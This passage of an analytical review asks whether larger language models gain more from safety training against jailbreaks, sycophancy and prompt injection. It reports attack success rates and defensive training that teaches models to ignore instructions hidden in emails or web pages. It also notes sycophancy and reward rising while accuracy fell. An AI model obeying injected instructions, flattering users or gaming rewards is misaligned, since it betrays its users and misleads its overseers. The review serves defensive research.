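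The advantage also largely disappeared when the same researchers trained models to resist sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. After consistency training, the smaller Gemma 2 model resisted the user's wrong answer on 61.7% of questions, up from 48.9%, and the larger model did so on 80.0%, up from 70.4%. Both gains are about 0.52 in log-odds. Preference training helped the smaller model far more, with a gain of 23 points compared with 1.5 for the larger model.

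*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) gives another reason to be cautious about attributing gains to size. It applied preference training to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Larger models were safer at the start, but the effect of training depended mostly on the model family. After 1,000 examples, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was safer than a Qwen model with 72 billion. The researchers could not explain the difference from what the developers had published.

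The training method may also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a version that presents examples in stages. Staged training produced safer models at all three sizes of Qwen3, and its advantage in percentage points grew with size. Larger models therefore gained more from switching methods, but this doesn't show that they gained more from either method than smaller models did.

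### When larger models start out more vulnerable

Larger models may not have a head start against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or web page. A model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following the attacker's.

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that the most capable of three Llama models without defensive training had the highest attack success rate on every test they compared. They then trained models of several sizes to answer the user's request and ignore instructions in the accompanying material.

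Training reduced the success rate of a strong attack tailored to each model from 87.0% to 20.7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and from 98.1% to 47.1% for one with 70 billion. The success rate fell more for the smaller model, both in percentage points (66 against 51) and as a proportion of its starting value. In log-odds, however, the larger model gained more (4.1 against 3.2).

The log-odds result is fragile. Before robustness training, the larger model withstood the attack on only about four of the 208 test examples, so one or two different outcomes would change its starting log-odds considerably. Because the smaller model was more robust both before and after training, which model gained more depends on the scale. In practice, the larger model remained much easier to attack.

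Results for two Qwen models look better for size:

| Test | 4 billion, before | After | 27 billion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker (instructions hidden in text) | 13.9% | 0.2% | 30.8% | 0.1% |
| InjecAgent (use of software tools) | 3.3% | 1.7% | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| AgentDojo (longer tasks with tools) | 3.4% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 2.2% |

On TaskTracker, the larger model was more vulnerable than the smaller one before training and slightly less vulnerable afterward, so it gained more on any scale. This counts as magnification if aptitude means general ability, but as compensation if it means baseline skill at resisting attacks, which the larger model had less of.

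The models also came from different generations of Qwen, and Chen and colleagues trained them with different settings. As in their Llama experiments, each model supplied its own example answers, so the larger one may again have learned from better examples.

The other two tests have another problem, because an attack succeeds only if the model can carry out the attacker's instructions. On AgentDojo, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 43% of its ordinary tasks before training, compared with 90% for the larger model. Some attacks on the smaller model may have failed because it couldn't carry out the instructions, which left less for defensive training to improve.

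*DefenseComposer* (2026) tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on AgentDojo tasks. The attack success rate was 0% both before and after Chen and colleagues' training. But even without an attack, the model completed only two of 40 tasks, often because it failed to produce a usable command. The lack of improvement is therefore not evidence about whether a small model can learn to resist prompt injection.

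Defensive training can itself produce this kind of false robustness, even in a larger model. An older version of the training cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but the model then completed only 6% of ordinary tasks, down from 60%. It had learned to ignore the last instruction it saw, which in these tasks was often the user's. Chen and colleagues fixed this largely by varying where the hostile instruction appeared during training.

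### Comparisons of finished models

Many other studies compare models only after training, so they don't measure gain. Their findings are mixed even as descriptions of final robustness:

- In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), larger Qwen2.5 models took up to 20 times as much computation to break, but attacks eventually succeeded about as often as against smaller ones.
- Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, scoring 1.94 against 1.71 in *The Granularity Gap* (2026). In the next generation, the larger models were slightly less sycophantic, at 1.46 against 1.53.
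- Among models that score other models' responses, one with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than versions with 1 billion and 8 billion, according to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026). As far as its researchers knew, none had undergone adversarial training.
- *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 models on learning from examples in a prompt, some of them hostile. Robustness generally rose with capacity, but only among models that could do the task in the first place, and a 3-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed one with 7 billion.

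*aiXamine* compared models of different sizes within families that share the same later training. It found that training strategy mattered more for safety than size alone. Models with the same base but different safety training often differed more than models from different developers.

System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* says that the small model compared favourably on many alignment measures with the more recent of Anthropic's larger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reported the reverse for a later generation, in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved on its predecessor on most alignment measures but fell short of the more capable Opus and Mythos models.

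Resistance to prompt injection has improved across recent Claude models. When the models controlled a web browser without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against the more capable Mythos Preview, according to figures VentureBeat took from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the rate for Opus 5 was zero across 129 browser scenarios. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

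These are large improvements, but newer models may also have had more or better defensive training.

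## How far findings about people apply to AI models

Experiments on AI models have not settled whether more capable models gain more from defensive training. The much longer record of research on people can help answer this question only if ability, training and the reasons for unequal gains are similar enough in people and in models.

### What counts as a model's ability

Two healthy adults rarely differ in brain size by a factor of two, but the largest model in the Qwen2.5 family has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. A study comparing people in the top and bottom thirds of a memory test therefore provides little evidence about models that differ this much in size.

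Model size is also an imperfect measure of ability. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics problems to four models that read both text and images. A newer model with 3 billion parameters averaged 41.5%, and an older one with 7 billion averaged 39.1%.

Models also differ in their training data. The Pythia models learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the Qwen2.5 models from 18 trillion. Howe and colleagues found that robustness varied less with size in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, and suspect this is partly because larger models wrote much of Qwen2.5's training text. If so, the small Qwen2.5 models are like lower-ability pupils who had excellent tutors.

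Earlier safety training is the biggest problem when comparing how much large and small models gain from training. Suppose a developer gives its flagship model far more safety training than its small model. The flagship will start out more robust but may gain little from a new defensive course because it has already learned most of the content. A researcher who knew only the models' sizes would conclude that large models learn defence poorly. Researchers can often avoid this problem by starting from a version that has had no safety training, as Howe and colleagues did in their classification experiments, whereas they cannot undo a person's past schooling.

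### What counts as the same training

Studies of people differ in what they hold constant. Foster and colleagues gave everyone 20 sessions of memory training, and the media-literacy course in Bihar gave every class the same four lessons. Koedinger and colleagues compared students' progress per attempt. The Army mostly trained recruits to a fixed standard and counted the trials they needed.

None of these studies measured computation. That probably doesn't matter much for people, since an hour of study takes roughly an hour of brain activity from anyone. But computation matters a lot when comparing models, because a larger model does more of it on each example, although with enough hardware it may finish just as soon. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation.

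Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared models on both measures. They trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes on mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Across 63 trained models, the results fitted

log L = −k × log X + E

L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, X is the number of examples or the amount of computation, and E sets the starting level. The slope k is the rate of learning. Each doubling of X multiplies L by 2^(−k), which removes about 7% of the remaining errors when k is 0.1 and about 13% when k is 0.2.

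Larger models had higher values of k for both examples and computation, though the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. With equal computation, the 32-billion model led the 72-billion one at first because it had completed more training steps. Larger models therefore had the advantage in both projects when trained on the same number of examples. With equal computation, smaller models had the advantage in the robustness experiments, but larger ones mostly did in mathematics. The tasks may explain this difference, since even the smallest Pythia model could sort email well, while a very small model may never solve a hard mathematics problem, however long it trains.

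Models seem to differ in learning rate while students in the same course hardly do, but the two findings use different scales. A small model that goes from 5% to 10% correct removes about 5% of its errors, and a large one that goes from 50% to 60% removes 20%. In log-odds, the scale Koedinger and colleagues used for students, the small model gains more (0.75 against 0.41). We therefore can't tell whether a higher k contradicts the student data until somebody analyses both on one scale.

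### Which mechanisms carry over

Compounding knowledge has a clear counterpart in reinforcement learning, where a model that already knows more has far more to learn from. In the method that Tan and colleagues used, the model answers each problem several times and learns from the contrast between its better and worse answers, so it has no contrast to learn from when every answer is wrong. With eight tries, a model with a 1% chance of success on each try gets at least one right answer on 8% of problems, while a model with a 30% chance does so on 94%.

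Very small models do seem to have a similar problem. *Technical Report* (2025), on teaching models the programming language Q, found that reinforcement learning improved larger models but not one with 1.5 billion parameters. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025), which trained models without an answer key, the mathematics scores of a model with 0.5 billion parameters nearly collapsed as the training problems got harder. This source of magnification should matter less in adversarial training, which usually supplies the correct response, so a weak model doesn't have to find it by luck.

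Limited working memory has a weaker parallel in AI models. A pupil may forget the start of an explanation before reaching its end, but a model can process a long document all at once, and fine-tuning changes its parameters directly. The closest parallel is when a model works through a problem. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compared a model's written-out reasoning to the notebook a person uses to spare short-term memory. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes errors in long reasoning to limited attention capacity, which would be a kind of memory limit, but Wu and colleagues, whose work it discusses, attribute them to small errors that accumulate from step to step.

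Entrenched habits do have a counterpart in AI models. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that when models are fine-tuned again, they tend to slip back towards the behaviour they learned in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. The paper's explanation is that safety training uses very little data compared with pre-training, so any later change to the model shifts the safety behaviour far more than the pre-trained behaviour. The tendency grew with model size and the amount of pre-training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) similarly found that longer pre-training can make a model harder to adapt, and argues that the problem is worst when the new task is unlike the old one.

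Studies of people tend to combine how much a learner gains from training with how much the learner keeps. These are separate questions for AI models, because a larger model might gain more from defensive training and also lose more of it when a customer later fine-tunes the model for another purpose.

Boredom is the weakest parallel between people and models. Overconfident people may ignore a lesson they think they don't need, whereas training makes a model process every example. Tan and colleagues found that repeating the same problems up to 25 times, instead of using new ones, did not significantly reduce models' performance. At 100 repetitions the models began to overfit, meaning they fit the training problems at the expense of new ones. Something that looks like boredom occurs when problems are too easy. A model that gets all eight tries right learns as little from them as one that gets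 all eight wrong. Such a model needs harder problems rather than the encouragement that might help a bored pupil.

### Fine-tuning weak and strong models

The remaining mechanism is redundant guidance. In people, guidance that experts don't need can make the best method for novices the worse one for experts. Fine-tuning experiments on topics other than robustness show whether the effect of a type of training depends at all on how strong the model is.

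Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on worked solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One set of solutions was short. The other came from a model that reasons at length, with second thoughts and checks along the way. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for some of the Qwen2.5 models:

| Model trained | After long solutions | After short solutions |
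|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

This is a crossover, and four Llama models switched in the same way, between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The size of the effect is less certain. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote the short solutions itself, so it had little to learn from them, and the 13.7-point advantage of long solutions for that model probably exaggerates the pattern. Li and colleagues also used a lighter fine-tuning method for models above 14 billion parameters. Neither problem affects the switch between 3 and 7 billion, but the differences there are only a few points. One of the five tests also has just 30 problems, so one more right answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points.

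The pattern doesn't much resemble expertise reversal, because the stronger models did better with the longer explanations. But those explanations were harder to follow, because they contain digressions and corrections. They seem closer to the heavy text and fast pace that suited able students in Snow's survey.

A model's knowledge seems to matter as well as its size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics lost much less performance from training on long solutions than a general model of the same size. Weak models could also benefit from some difficult material. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.9 after training on a mix of one part long solutions to four parts short ones, which was higher than its score after training on either type alone.

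The experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closer to expertise reversal. They compared imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, with two versions of reinforcement learning, called GRPO and DAPO. This is much like comparing worked examples with discovery learning, and the researchers also tested the models before training:

| Model | Score before | Gain from imitation | Gain from GRPO | Gain from DAPO |
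|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion | 30.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 39.1 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 41.5 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 48.9 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 7.1 |

Imitation worked better than reinforcement learning for the weakest model, but worse for the strongest. Yu and colleagues also trained the models by imitation before applying DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. Compared with DAPO alone, this raised the scores of the three weaker models by 7.0, 3.6 and 1.6 points, from weakest to strongest, and lowered the strongest model's score by 0.1 points. With GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, the benefit followed a less regular pattern but was again smallest for the strongest model.

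Guidance that helped weak models did not help the strongest one, though it did no clear harm. Expertise may explain this, but so might the source of the worked solutions. The strongest of the four models wrote some of them, and it would have learned little by imitating itself. To rule this out, researchers would need a teacher much stronger than all four models.

The table also shows why "do stronger models gain more?" may be a poor question. The weakest model gained least from all three methods, but the order of gains among the other models depended on the method. A much larger study supports this. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned over 1,000 models and found that some kinds of training data helped every model on a given task, while the effect of other kinds varied substantially from model to model.

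### Instructions that stop helping

More researchers have studied guidance in prompts, the text a model receives when someone uses it. Because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, these studies can show whether redundant guidance worsens a model's answers, but not whether it impairs learning. Most experiments on expertise reversal in people measure the effect on learning.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that putting worked mathematics examples in the prompt helped weak or older models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Stronger models usually did as well or better without the examples. Part of the benefit in earlier tests came from the scoring software, which often missed correct answers unless the model copied the format of the examples.

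The strong models seem to have ignored the examples. When Cheng and colleagues replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX", the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did about as well as before. This differs from the usual account of expertise reversal, in which experts can't help spending attention on explanations they don't need.

Actual harm is rarer. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared a prompt full of rules, including a ban on using outside common sense, with a plain request to think step by step. On school mathematics problems, the rules raised accuracy from 91% to 93% for GPT-4o mini and from 93% to 97% for GPT-4o, but lowered it from 96.36% to 94.00% for GPT-5. The first two models were tested on 100 problems each, so the gains were two and four answers. GPT-5 was tested on 1,317 problems, so its loss was about 31 answers.

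Khan attributes the new errors to GPT-5 taking the rules too literally. On that account, the apparent reversal comes from a bad rule rather than a redundant one. Stronger models may be more vulnerable to bad rules because they follow instructions more closely. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models followed "skills", files of written guidance for a type of task. The best model scored 88 out of 100, and several weaker ones scored between 57 and 60.

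Developers report similar experiences. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes removing over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding tool for its newest models, with no measurable loss on coding tests. Older models had needed many of those instructions. This shows that the instructions were redundant for the newest models, but not that they did harm. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models can make the output worse, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that old prompts can narrow the model's search for a solution. Neither guide gives figures to support its warning.

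*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general reversal. It tested 18 combinations of model and software on 87 professional tasks, with and without skills, and every combination did better with skills. The weakest combination passed 16.0% of tasks without skills and gained only 4.1 percentage points with them. The strongest passed 51.5% without skills and gained 15.8 points. The largest gain was 25.7 points, for a combination that started at 32.7%.

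These skills contained specialist knowledge that even strong models may have lacked. They added 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics, probably because models already had more of the mathematical knowledge. So whether guidance is redundant seems to depend on a model's knowledge of the task, not on its overall capability.

Results for other kinds of guidance are just as mixed:

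- In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), examples helped strong models substantially. GPT-6.1 Terra passed 80% accuracy on a task about tracking positions in a network after seeing 32 of them.
- *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that elaborate prompts helped GPT-5 Thinking and hurt the smaller GPT-5 mini, the opposite of expertise reversal. They also hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro.
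- In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), examples added an average of 23.9 points on news articles but 3.4 on legal text. Only one model, with 70 billion parameters, got worse on both.
- *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that large models lost to small ones on 7.7% of problems, mostly by reasoning too much. An extra instruction, to be brief, could help them.

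### Learning the wrong lesson

An able learner might also learn something other than what the training was for. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 practice attacks with one program, and all of them end in odd punctuation. A model could learn to recognise attempts at manipulation, or it could learn to refuse anything with odd punctuation. Either would bring the attack success rate close to zero on similar attacks. Employees can similarly learn to spot their own company's practice phishing messages rather than phishing in general.

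Models do sometimes learn such shortcuts. Chen and colleagues accidentally taught one model to ignore the last instruction it received. Li and colleagues trained student models to imitate strong reasoners and found that the words the students became more likely to use were mostly matters of style, such as "wait" and "but". In some of the reinforcement learning by Yu and colleagues, the reward kept rising while accuracy on mathematics tests fell.

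It is less clear that more capable models are more prone to this. A larger model can detect subtler regularities, including accidental ones, and Tan and colleagues found that larger models got worse at logic puzzles after training on mathematics. But in the experiments by Howe and colleagues, what larger models learned often seemed to depend less on where the hostile text appeared.

If every practice attack in training contains odd punctuation, a model may learn to refuse messages with that punctuation instead of learning to recognise attacks. Developers can check for this shortcut by testing the model on attacks without the punctuation and harmless messages with it. A model that falls for the attacks and refuses the harmless messages is relying on the punctuation. Without such a test, a larger gain for a more capable model may only mean that it recognised the practice attacks faster.

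### Hypotheses from people, tests on models

There is a good case that experiments on models make the human evidence unnecessary. A researcher can copy a model and train each copy differently, so the same learner gets both kinds of training, which is impossible with people. Researchers can also use thousands of attacks to measure a model's starting level precisely enough that regression to the mean becomes a minor problem. Results can extend to larger models in the same family. Tan and colleagues used models of up to 32 billion parameters to predict closely how fast a 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Theories about people have a poor record of predicting interactions even in people, as Project MATCH showed.

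The human evidence is still worth keeping because it can help researchers decide which experiments to run on models. They vary model size because it is easy to vary, but often leave the training method unchanged. Educational psychologists learned over decades that who gains can depend on the training method, and that knowledge of the subject may matter more than general ability. The fine-tuning results give both ideas some support in models. Neither would be obvious from comparing attack success rates by model size alone.

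Human evidence is therefore useful for choosing what to test but poor for predicting the results. Researchers could, for example, take models of several sizes with no earlier safety training and teach some to resist attacks by imitating good responses and others by trial and reward. If defence follows the same pattern as mathematics did in Yu and colleagues' experiment, the weakest models will need the good responses and the strongest will do better without them.
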